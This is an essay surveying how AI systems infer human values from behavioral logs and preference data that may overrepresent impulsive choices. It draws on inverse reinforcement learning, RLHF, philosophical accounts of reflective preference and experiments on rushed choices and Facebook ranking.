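# Inferring human values from data that overrepresents impulsive behavior

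## How do machines infer values from behavior, and where could impulses mislead them?

Value learning means inferring what people value from data about them, so that a computer system can act on it. Social media feeds and chatbots depend on some version of it, because nobody can write down in advance everything a user cares about. Most of the data come from behavior, such as what people click, how long they watch, and which of two chatbot answers they pick. People do much of this quickly and regret some of it, so a system that learns from these data may mistake an impulse for something the person would stand by after thinking it over.

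A model can predict a person's behavior well and still fail to identify what the person values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) show this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that sees only the smoking can predict with near certainty that the person will smoke tomorrow, but it should conclude very little about their values, because data from a contented smoker would look the same.

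In 2022, 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit, 53.3% tried and only 8.8% succeeded, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation* by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues. In Great Britain in 2024, 56.2% of smokers intended to quit, according to the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025). If the American answers are accurate, a system would be wrong about two thirds of smokers if it assumed they all wanted to smoke, and about the other third if it assumed they all wanted to quit. But these answers are stated preferences, which people can give hastily or for show, and VanFrank and colleagues warn that respondents may have said what sounded good.

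### From choices to a score

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices by assuming that people choose what they want. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences. Under this assumption, a smoker who buys a pack every morning prefers smoking to whatever else the money would have bought. The assumption rules out the possibility that the smoker buys on impulse, against their own wishes. A record of choices yields a ranking of the options, and if the choices are also consistent in certain ways, the ranking can take the form of a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how machine learning adopted this approach, often without argument.

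Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, make the assumption explicit. They write D(X) for the choice a person actually makes, where X stands for the person's tastes and circumstances, and D\*(X) for the choice the same person would make after careful thought, with all the information feasibly available at the time. The gap between them is the error:

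$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

Revealed preference assumes that the error ε is zero or negligible. Recommender systems, which select what each user sees, make a slightly weaker assumption, that people's errors average out to zero once the system has accounted for the person and the choice. If the smoker would choose to stop after careful thought, neither assumption holds, because the error is in the same direction every day.

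Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the idea from single choices to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, a formula that scores situations or actions, and the software searches for behavior that earns a high total. IRL instead starts with the observed actions of a person or agent, called the demonstrator, and infers a reward function that would explain them. To do this, it also needs a description of the setting and an assumption about how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. Often many reward functions would explain the same actions, so Evans and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which starts with a probability for each candidate and raises it for candidates that make the observed actions likely.

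Chatbot developers use a method closely related to IRL. They use human judgments to train a reward model, which gives each output a single numerical score. Typically, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the answers they picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

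Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. No fact settles which poem is better, so the reader's choice is the only evidence. Lambert points out that a single number has to represent many considerations. People's preferences also shift as they label a long series of examples, though the usual training setup treats each label as independent of the previous one.

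### What counts as a mistake

Nobody chooses perfectly, so a learner needs some account of error. Most IRL methods and most reward models use the same one, Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')]\big)}$$

Here P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, and U(c) is the utility of what follows. People seldom know exactly what an option will bring, so the formula uses the expected value, 𝔼, which is an average over the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is. The exponential function, exp, keeps every term positive and turns differences in value into ratios of probability. Dividing by the sum over all options c′ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely choice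 follows value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches one.

With only two options, the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on β and the difference in their values. This makes the rule easy to apply to a rater who compares two chatbot answers. Under this rule, the rater usually picks the better answer and makes mistakes mostly when the two are close in value.

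Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review justifications for the rule that go beyond convenience. One derives it as the distribution that matches certain facts about observed behavior while assuming as little as possible beyond them. Another derives it from agents who must spend energy to find out which option is best. But the rule treats mistakes as random and serious mistakes as rare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best option in systematic ways. For instance, people respond to how a choice is framed, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Giving in to the same craving every morning is also systematic. Evans and colleagues warn that if a learner treats such behavior as random noise, it may infer that the person does not prefer the option they keep failing to choose.

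### Logs and web text

Recommender systems learn mainly from behavioral logs, which are records of clicks, viewing time, purchases, likes and ratings. Platforms call the amount of this interaction "engagement" and use it as a sign of what users want. A typical entry records the user, the action, the item and the time, but not the reason for the action. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is similar data, because it expresses a judgment but is recorded only as a quick act.

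Language models learn to predict the next word in web text, which includes posts, comments, reviews, articles and stories. This training produces a model of what people write, and so indirectly of what they do and say they want, rather than a reward function. The smoker's purchase log contains a pack of cigarettes every morning. The smoker's posts might mention the cigarettes too, along with a vow to quit and a joke about the last time the vow failed. Text can therefore contain the regret that a log omits, although posting is also a behavior and is sometimes impulsive.

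*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found in an experiment that people's choices conveyed their preferences more effectively than the instructions they wrote for an AI agent. As few as two choices matched the predictive value of a written prompt. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting a preference into words. Their subjects also misjudged which method worked better and often opted for the less accurate one. However, the experiment measured predictive value, and the example of the smoker shows that what a person predictably chooses can be far from what they endorse.

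### Fast and slow choices

Psychologists distinguish choices that people make quickly and almost automatically, usually labeled "system 1", from choices they make with deliberation, labeled "system 2". A writer can use these labels without believing that people have two separate minds. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, adopt the terms "for evocativeness" and set aside their other psychological connotations.

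In their model, a user scrolls through a stream of items. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. If users had only system 2, longer sessions would mean happier users, and engagement would be a fair measure of value. But because system 1 can keep them scrolling, a session can run long while the user gets almost nothing from it. The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare, yet it can still make them worse off because it uses time spent as a measure of enjoyment.

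Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, a view philosophers dispute. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues suspect that much of the behavior platforms measure is quite automatic, and they use the word "preferences" in a similar way. A summary of their work from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes this usage as shorthand, since nobody can know definitively what someone truly wants.

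People usually want the things they choose quickly. For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. Habit triggered 65% of the behaviors, and 76% of all the behaviors matched what the person intended, so at least 41% were both automatic and intended. A learner that discarded every fast choice would therefore lose a lot of good evidence.

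### A skewed sample and a misread act

Impulses can mislead a learner in two ways. The sample may contain a larger share of impulsive acts than the person's life does, or the learner may treat an impulsive act as if it reflected a considered preference.

A machine can misread a person's values even when its data don't overrepresent impulsive behavior. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has settled on keeping a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the small bags always run out and orders large ones, then more large ones. Its sample is sound because it records all of the owner's snacking, but it has learned what the owner will eat rather than what the owner prefers, which it was supposed to learn. More data of the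 same kind would improve its predictions without correcting this error.

The same paper gives an example that does not involve temptation. Software that reads x-rays usually learns from radiologists' past diagnoses, and studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A training set drawn mostly from late hours would overrepresent tired diagnoses, but even in a set that covered every hour evenly, it would be a mistake to treat each tired diagnosis as the radiologist's best judgment. To correct for fatigue, the designers would need to know how long each radiologist had been working, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say such data sets typically do not record.

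A learner can mistake impulses for considered preferences, and its data can also overrepresent impulsive choices. Suppose, for illustration, that a person makes 1,000 choices in a month, 200 of them on impulse, and on reflection would disown half of the impulsive choices and none of the others. A learner that treats every choice as a considered preference would be wrong about 100 of them, or 10%. If an app records only 100 of the choices, 60 of them impulsive, the same learner would be wrong about 30%. Reweighting the data to match the month's actual share of impulsive choices would reduce the error to 10%, but no further, because the learner would still treat every choice as a considered preference. Another learner might recognize every disowned choice but not correct for the skewed sample. It would judge each recorded choice correctly but estimate that the person acts on impulse 60% of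 the time instead of 20%.

### Overrepresented compared with what?

Data can overrepresent impulsive acts only relative to a baseline, and there are several possible baselines. One is the person's whole life, measured by number of acts or by hours. Another is the population, since a log might sample each user's behavior fairly and still contain too much from the most impulsive users. For a system with a narrow job, the best baseline may be the choices it will influence. A video recommender's data would then be compared with people's viewing choices rather than with unrelated ones, such as how they pick a dentist.

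*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to providing a measured baseline for daily life. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, carried devices that prompted them seven times a day to report any current or recent desire. They reported 7,827 desires. About 47% conflicted at least somewhat with the person's other goals, and people tried to resist 42%. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of the rest. These rates imply that people had first tried to resist about 15% of the desires they acted on.

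The 15% figure has limits. Most of the participants were students, and the average age was 25. The study counted desires, so it missed anything people did without noticing a desire. Resistance is also a narrow test of impulsiveness, since someone can act on impulse without a struggle and regret it only later. If every act triggered by habit counts as impulsive, the share in the study by Rebar and colleagues is 65%. A log in which 40% of acts were impulsive under the chosen test would greatly overrepresent impulses relative to the 15% baseline but underrepresent them relative to the 65% one.

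## What is a reflective preference, and should it outrank an impulse?

A learner can treat a cigarette or a late-night click as a mistake only if it has a standard to compare the act with. One candidate is the person's reflective preference, which is what they would endorse after deliberating, whether or not they ever do. Philosophers have more often defended idealized preferences, which are what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. The two can differ. A smoker might think hard, conclude that doctors exaggerate the risks and prefer to keep smoking, even if the same person would prefer to quit when better informed. Philosophers and economists dispute whether either kind of preference exists in a definite form, and whether it should override what the person wants in the moment.

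### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for a standard among the desires people already have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he separates first-order desires, such as the desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He gives most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if they wanted to feel a craving, to understand their patients better, but didn't want to act on it.

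*Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of Frankfurt's argument, presents his comparison of three addicts who all take a drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt calls the third a wanton, someone who "does not care about his will" and follows whichever desire is strongest.

On this account, a smoker who wishes to quit is an unwilling addict, who identifies with the wish to quit and not with the craving. A researcher could try to find such smokers by asking them. The American smokers who told a survey that they wanted to quit were presumably reporting second-order volitions, at least if they answered honestly.

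But second-order volitions are still desires, and the philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why they should have any special claim to represent the person. If they need backing from third-order desires, those need backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had held that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later admitted that the idea was "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later repairs stop the regress but don't explain what makes someone a person rather than a wanton.

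The philosopher Scanlon points to another possibility, that a desire may be truly someone's own because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, whether or not they freely adopted it. A smoker's desire for a weekly cigarette with an old friend might then count as their own, while their desire for one alone at seven in the morning might not. On this view, a second-order volition can also have a weak claim to authority, such as a wish to stop dancing that comes from an upbringing full of shame.

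### What a better-informed self would want

Frankfurt's account takes people's desires as they are, including any that rest on mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would be bad for her. He also imagines that he would love pineapple if he tried it but has no desire to, so something can be good for a person who doesn't want it. On full information accounts, a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew what their options were like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that people fully acquainted with two options are the right judges of which is better.

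Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires one at a time. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without praise, pressure or moral language from anyone else. Brandt calls this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he considers a desire rational if it survives and irrational if it fades. A smoker, for example, would picture diseased lungs each time the craving came. If the craving survived because nicotine dependence doesn't respond to facts, Brandt's test would apparently count it as rational, even for a smoker who longs to be rid of it.

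The economist John Harsanyi deals with that case more directly in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*. He separates the preferences people show in their behavior from their "true" preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He lists strong emotion among the things that can make behavior misleading. A smoker with a strong craving is in the wrong state of mind, so the morning purchase would be poor evidence of a true preference. But Harsanyi's definition relies on a prior view of which states of mind suit rational choice, and most of the dispute about impulses is over that view.

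Asking what an idealized smoker would want for themselves raises a further problem. If that self no longer craves nicotine, it has no use for a nicotine patch, but the actual smoker might badly need one. Peter Railton's account, in *Facts and Values* (1986), avoids this by turning the idealized self into an adviser. On this account, a person's good is what their fully informed and clear-thinking self would want them to want, given their actual situation. In a companion article, *Moral Realism*, Railton describes a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. The smoker's adviser would know about the cravings and the failed attempts to quit, and so might recommend patches, cutting down first, or even smoking through a hard month and quitting afterward.

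### Extrapolating a volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an idealization of what people want as the starting goal for a future superintelligent AI. He uses "volition" to mean what a person wants, which can differ from what they decide. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B even though he chose A.

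Yudkowsky then idealizes much more than Fred's knowledge. He extrapolates what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

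Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. For a smoker who has already tried to quit, the wish to stop is a short distance away, because the smoker would readily agree with it. For a contented smoker it is more distant, if it exists at all. Yudkowsky gives distant selves more power to forbid than to command, so a wiser self that nobody can yet understand may have a good claim to forbid something the person would regret, but a much weaker claim to insist on some specific and baffling good.

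Yudkowsky's proposal still gives some weight to a momentary impulse, though the predictable horror of a future self may outweigh it. He also warns that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. His proposal concerns humankind as a whole, and the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He suggests that the outcome should be a small set of background rules rather than the management of individual lives, so the system might not address one person's smoking at all.

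### Could one self judge every life?

A fully informed self would presumably need to know what each possible life is like to live. Sobel raised a difficulty with this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). If the idealized self experiences the lives one after another, its memories of the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel. A life of unquestioning faith, for example, would feel different to someone who remembered a dozen other lives. The self could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that it would be a reliable judge after such a shock. Learning about the lives from reports would avoid both problems, but a report may fail to convey what an experience is like.

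Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that people need a suitable character to appreciate a way of life. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about a dangerous career and form different impressions of it. A self that could appreciate every life might have to be so unlike the original person that its judgments would have no obvious authority over that person.

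A defender can reply by requiring less of reflection. Brandt requires only the information that science and public evidence make available at the time. The considered choice that Ludwig and colleagues call D\* doesn't require much information either. And the smoker doesn't need to rank every possible life, only to compare the next few years with and without cigarettes. Former smokers have lived both ways, so they come close to Mill's ideal of a judge acquainted with both options. But they are a selected group, because people who found quitting unbearable mostly went back to smoking.

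### Why idealize at all?

The accounts above are mostly subjectivist, meaning that a thing is good for someone because they have the right sort of desire for it. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why, if desires make things good, we shouldn't use the desires that people actually have.

He compares idealization to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to check the battery. Likewise, it makes sense to improve someone's knowledge and reasoning if their desires are a way of detecting what is good for them. But a subjectivist denies that there is anything independent to detect.

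Enoch considers other justifications for idealizing desires. Idealized desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but a theory needs more support than that, because many theories could yield the same verdicts. People also try to imagine their options more fully before choosing, but Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that some options really are better. He allows that a philosopher who openly sets out to revise the everyday idea of value escapes most of the criticism. Sobel points out that this is a large exception, since Brandt and Railton both presented their accounts as revisions of this kind.

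Sobel's main reply is that idealization gives a person an accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavors, make sure the person is equally hungry each time and have them cleanse their palate between tastings. The tester doesn't need to believe that one flavor is best, and the test can even be double-blind. The person's own liking still settles the answer, but they are now responding to the ice cream instead of to leftover toothpaste. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to give the answers they already favored would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to discover. A rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, objects that these theories seldom let all of a person's actual responses count.

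Sobel's reply works well for the untasted pineapple, but less well for someone who has smoked for twenty years and knows exactly what a cigarette is like. Better information might still give this person a more vivid sense of old age with emphysema, or of waking up without a craving. But the craving is not ignorance, so a theory that removes it needs another justification, perhaps the smoker's own wish to be rid of it. Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that both sides have overlooked how much the roles of idealization can differ within a subjectivist theory. Correcting a false belief about an option does seem to be a different role from removing a desire.

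### Ideal selves that disagree

Even if idealization is justified, the smoker has many possible ideal selves, and they may want different things. Suppose one version reads a memoir by a man dying of lung disease and then an essay in praise of living for the moment, while another reads them in the opposite order. Both have the same information, but the text each read first may affect how it responds to the second. The facts also don't determine how to weigh several extra years of life against a daily pleasure. If the designer of the procedure requires the ideal self to be calm, that requirement already favors the evening vow over the morning craving.

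Letting the smoker choose the procedure may not work, because someone who is torn about cigarettes may also be torn about how to decide, and some people would choose a procedure that kept out unwelcome facts. Letting the idealized smoker choose is circular, because each procedure produces a different idealized smoker. The idealized smoker's approval is also too easy a test to pass, since people who have been through a cult's indoctrination often recommend it.

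Yudkowsky recognizes that it is circular to define wisdom as what people would think if they were wiser. He would start with changes that engineers could specify, such as giving people more knowledge and more time to think, and then let these idealized people improve the definition repeatedly. The result might depend on the starting point, which Yudkowsky would accept as long as the result is a good place to live.

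A person's ideal selves may also agree on some things. Nearly every plausible version of someone who has tried to quit a habit five times may want to stop, even if these versions disagree about religion or work. A system could act on what they share and leave the rest to the person. This would fall short of finding the person's true preferences, and on some of the remaining questions the person may not have a true preference until they make up their mind.

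### The economists' version of the dispute

Economists have a practical need for an answer, because they judge policies by whether people get what they want. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep the link to choice while dropping the assumption that all choices are equally informative. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe a choice situation by the set of options, X, and the conditions surrounding the choice, d, such as the time of day or the way someone presents the options. C(X, d) is whatever the person would choose there. An option x is then unambiguously better than y when the person never chooses y while x is available:

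$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in\mathcal{G}^*\text{ that contains both } x \text{ and } y$$

The set 𝒢\* contains the situations that the economist treats as relevant to welfare. Suppose a smoker would pick a patch over a cigarette when choosing at night for the next morning, but picks the cigarette when choosing in the morning. If both situations are in 𝒢\*, the method ranks neither option above the other. The economist can rank them only by removing one of the situations from the set. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or processed information about them badly.

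Their earlier article *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) gives such a reason for addictive drugs. In their model, a cue such as the smell of smoke can tip a person from a "cold" mode, in which they weigh the consequences, into a "hot" mode, in which they consume the drug regardless of what they would otherwise prefer. The model is based on research suggesting that addictive substances disrupt how the brain learns to forecast pleasure. The people in the model know this happens to them and try to avoid the cues. On this view, many of the smoker's cigarettes are mistakes, and an economist may discount the choices made in hot mode. The argument depends on evidence about how addiction works, so it doesn't automatically extend to every quick or tempting choice. We would need separate evidence that someone who opens a video on a whim is in a comparable state.

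In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the wider project of cleaning up people's preferences. They argue that much of behavioral economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that the economist's task is to work out what the inner agent wants. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. They consider a diner who chooses cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays at the front. Even if this diner had unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control, the appeal of the cake might depend on where it sits. No rule of logic requires a desire to stay the same when the display changes.

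Bernheim and Rangel have a partial answer, because their relation P\* compares choices without referring to an inner agent and can leave the cake and the fruit unranked. But an economist who wants to rank them has to say which choices are errors, and the diner may not have missed any fact. The smoker is an easier case, since there is independent evidence of a disrupted process and smokers themselves often call their choice a mistake.

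Sugden instead proposes valuing people's opportunities to get what they might want, without deciding which of their desires is the real one. A shop that sold both cigarettes and nicotine patches would do well by this standard. It is harder to apply to a recommender system, which can show only a few items at once and has to put one first.

### In defense of impulses

The examples so far have mostly been cravings, which makes reflection look good. But people are glad afterward that they followed many other impulses, such as dancing in the kitchen, making a joke, or turning off the road to see a pretty village. Some pleasures depend on not deliberating. A calm, careful state of mind might suit choosing a pension but not finding out whether a joke is funny.

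Someone may also decide, on reflection, to act on impulse. A person who has planned every holiday to the hour might resolve to follow their whims on the next one. In Frankfurt's terms, they have a second-order volition in favor of their impulses. A learner that gave reflective preferences priority would have to respect those impulses, at least on that holiday.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that an impulse can be right when considered judgment is wrong. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is helping Jim escape from slavery but believes that this is theft from Jim's owner and that he ought to turn Jim in. When Huck meets men hunting for runaways, he can't bring himself to do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Huck takes this for weakness. Arpaly argues that time with Jim has led Huck to see him as a person, though Huck has never put that into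 words, and that his reluctance responds to Jim's personhood, which his explicit beliefs ignore.

Huck is a problem for Frankfurt's account because he seems to want his conscience to win, so the account would favor his conscience over his impulse to protect Jim. Harsanyi or Railton can say that Huck would give up his beliefs about slavery if he were fully informed, so his impulse agrees with his idealized preference. That may well be right, but the idealized preference is then far from anything Huck would report. An interviewer who asked him to think carefully about Jim would have recorded the wrong answer. The impulse to kill that Yudkowsky's Fred has and Huck's impulse to protect both conflict with what each believes about right and wrong, so an observer can't tell which one to trust just by knowing that it is an impulse.

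Huck's case is about morality, though, and protecting Jim puts Huck in danger, so it doesn't show that impulses are good guides to a person's own welfare. Arpaly's *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) has an example closer to that question. Emily believes she should finish her chemistry doctorate, but she grows restless and unhappy, and one day she quits on an impulse she herself considers irrational. Arpaly suggests that Emily may have been responding all along to good evidence that the program didn't suit her, even though she hadn't considered that evidence when she deliberated. A value learner that discounted her quitting as impulsive would lose its best evidence about what she should do.

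These examples don't justify the desire for the cigarette, but they are evidence against any rule that ranks preferences by how long the person thought about them. How much weight a desire deserves seems to depend on whether it responds to things the person has reason to care about, and both fast and slow choices can fail to do this.

### Roles and changing preferences

Neither impulses nor idealized preferences have uncontested authority, so some researchers question whether an AI system should aim at a person's preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can rely on informed preferences when a user is still learning the facts or hasn't thought a question through. But they object that people's values can also change through drift, deliberate effort or an addictive environment, and the later preferences need not be any better informed than the earlier ones. In those cases,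 the system can't use extra information to determine whether to serve the earlier preferences or the later ones.

They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role. They argue that much chatbot training already works this way. People who rate answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are judging how well an answer meets a criterion, and seldom saying what they want for their own lives. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. It would stay uncertain about what the user wants, and when a choice is hard, it would inform the user without claiming to know the best option. It would pay attention to the values behind a request, leave room for those values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to help harm others.

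How a system should respond to the smoker depends on its role. A grocery service that receives an order for cigarettes from an adult might reasonably fill it. An assistant that the same person has asked for help with quitting might remind them of the plan before placing the order, though a good one would not ignore the order. Neither needs a complete theory of the smoker's true self. But even with role norms, the assistant still has to learn about the person to recognize which values lie behind a request. Someone also has to write the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them, which would make part of the dispute about impulses a public argument about what good assistance is, rather than a question about each person's psychology.

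Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put more emphasis on how systems shape their users. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The smoker's craving, plan to cut down, self-image as a runner and concern for their children might belong to different layers and conflict. All four layers change over time, and Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct preferences as they act. After a difficult choice, for instance, people often come to value the option they took more highly, especially if their initial preference was weak. The way people are asked can also affect their preferences. They view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

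If that is right, a system that waits to discover a fixed preference may be helping to create one. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem, in which a system's actions affect both the world and what people want from it. Designers should limit that influence so that people's values develop coherently, rest on accurate beliefs, stay free of manipulation and remain ones that people endorse on reflection. The last condition again raises the question of whose reflection counts, because a system that changed the smoker's preferences would also have changed the person whose endorsement it needs. Kanwal and Tran note that public health workers already treat preferences for smoking as legitimate targets for intervention, on the grounds that misinformation, addiction and exposure helped form them. The designers of a video feed or chatbot could cite the same grounds for steering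 users toward almost anything, so they would need evidence of how a particular preference arose and, ideally, the person's agreement before the steering began.

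## Do behavioral logs overrepresent impulsive choices?

Researchers can study how many of the choices in a log are impulsive, even though philosophers may never agree on how much authority an impulse has. The most direct method would be to draw a random sample of entries from a platform's log, find out how the person made each choice, and compare the impulsive share with a baseline such as the rest of that person's day. Logs rarely record enough to do this. Researchers have instead put people under time pressure to see how their choices change, compared what a platform shows its users with what the users say they want, or compared people's plans with what they later did.

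### Choosing a film in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested one kind of automatic response, the tendency to favor people like oneself, in a laboratory experiment. They showed 981 Americans 42 films, three at a time, and asked them to pick four, promising a link to watch one of the four. Each film came with a real review under the name of a supposed recommender, such as Darnell P. or Meredith H. The names suggested a race and a gender, and the researchers assigned them at random, so a name carried no information about the film.

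About half the subjects had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a less stressful clock. Unhurried subjects were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to share their race or gender, and rushed subjects were 3.1 points more likely. Subjects chose films from other recommenders only about 18% of the time, so 3.1 points is a sizable advantage for a name to give. In a regression on the same choices, the effect for unhurried subjects was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and rushing added 2.1 points.

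The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. They tested both on the same group of people, whose choices had not been used to train either algorithm. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by members of a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about 1 place higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

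The experiment assigned time pressure at random, so it can isolate the effect of hurrying in a way that a platform's own data cannot. Similar people choosing among the same films produced different training data when they had to hurry, and the algorithms learned different things from it. It is less clear how closely the countdown resembles ordinary scrolling, because scrolling is quick but seldom stressful, and one subject called the timer "kind of scary".

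A second experiment, with 753 white men, complicates the result. Agan and colleagues chose this group because it made "people like oneself" easier to define. The men favored own-group recommenders by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 points when rushed. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out favoritism of more than 2 points in either condition. The algorithms trained on these choices still ranked own-group films higher, by 1.9 places after unhurried choices and 3.3 after rushed ones.

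Agan and colleagues explain how an algorithm can show a bias that is hard to detect in the choices it learned from. The algorithm groups similar choices and averages out individual quirks, which makes a small but steady difference between groups easier to detect. Ranking then turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places on a list. This explanation accounts less well for the difference between the two algorithms, because the rushed men showed slightly less favoritism than the unhurried ones. Each condition produced only one trained algorithm, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

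The ranking can also affect the next round of data. In a third experiment, 757 white men all chose in a hurry. Some saw a randomly ordered list, and others saw a list ordered by the algorithm trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. Favoritism was 0.8 points with the random order and 4.3 points with the algorithm's order, because people tend to start at the top and stop early. A platform that logged choices from the algorithm's list would record about five times as much favoritism, and most of it would come from the platform's own ranking. A log can therefore overrepresent an automatic response even if people respond no more automatically than before.

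### Two Facebook algorithms

To find out whether this happens outside the laboratory, Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed orders posts and learns from quick acts such as scrolling and liking. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions about whom to add. In a survey of 300 users, people reported more deliberation about adding friends than about interacting with posts on all nine of the researchers' measures, although the gap on a combined index was a modest 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much a quantity typically varies.)

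For the main audit, 662 American users shared their screens on video calls. Research assistants recorded the first 60 items in each user's News Feed and what race they perceived each poster to be. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely). Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed ranked those from people of the user's own race 1.2 places higher. The researchers also recorded friend suggestions for 436 users. They found no detectable difference in how these were ranked and could rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places.

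The results were similar among 200 users in India, with groups defined by religion. News Feed placed posts from people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, 1.1 places higher. The difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places and not statistically significant, but the smaller sample could not rule out a difference of 0.8 places.

The American users rated posts from their own race and from other races almost identically, which suggests that News Feed isn't simply giving people what they want. The users could have been hiding a preference, but the researchers hadn't told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users they asked guessed its purpose. Agan and colleagues add that users would have to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group to hide a bias. That seems too strong, since a user could hide it by rating every post from another group slightly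 generously.

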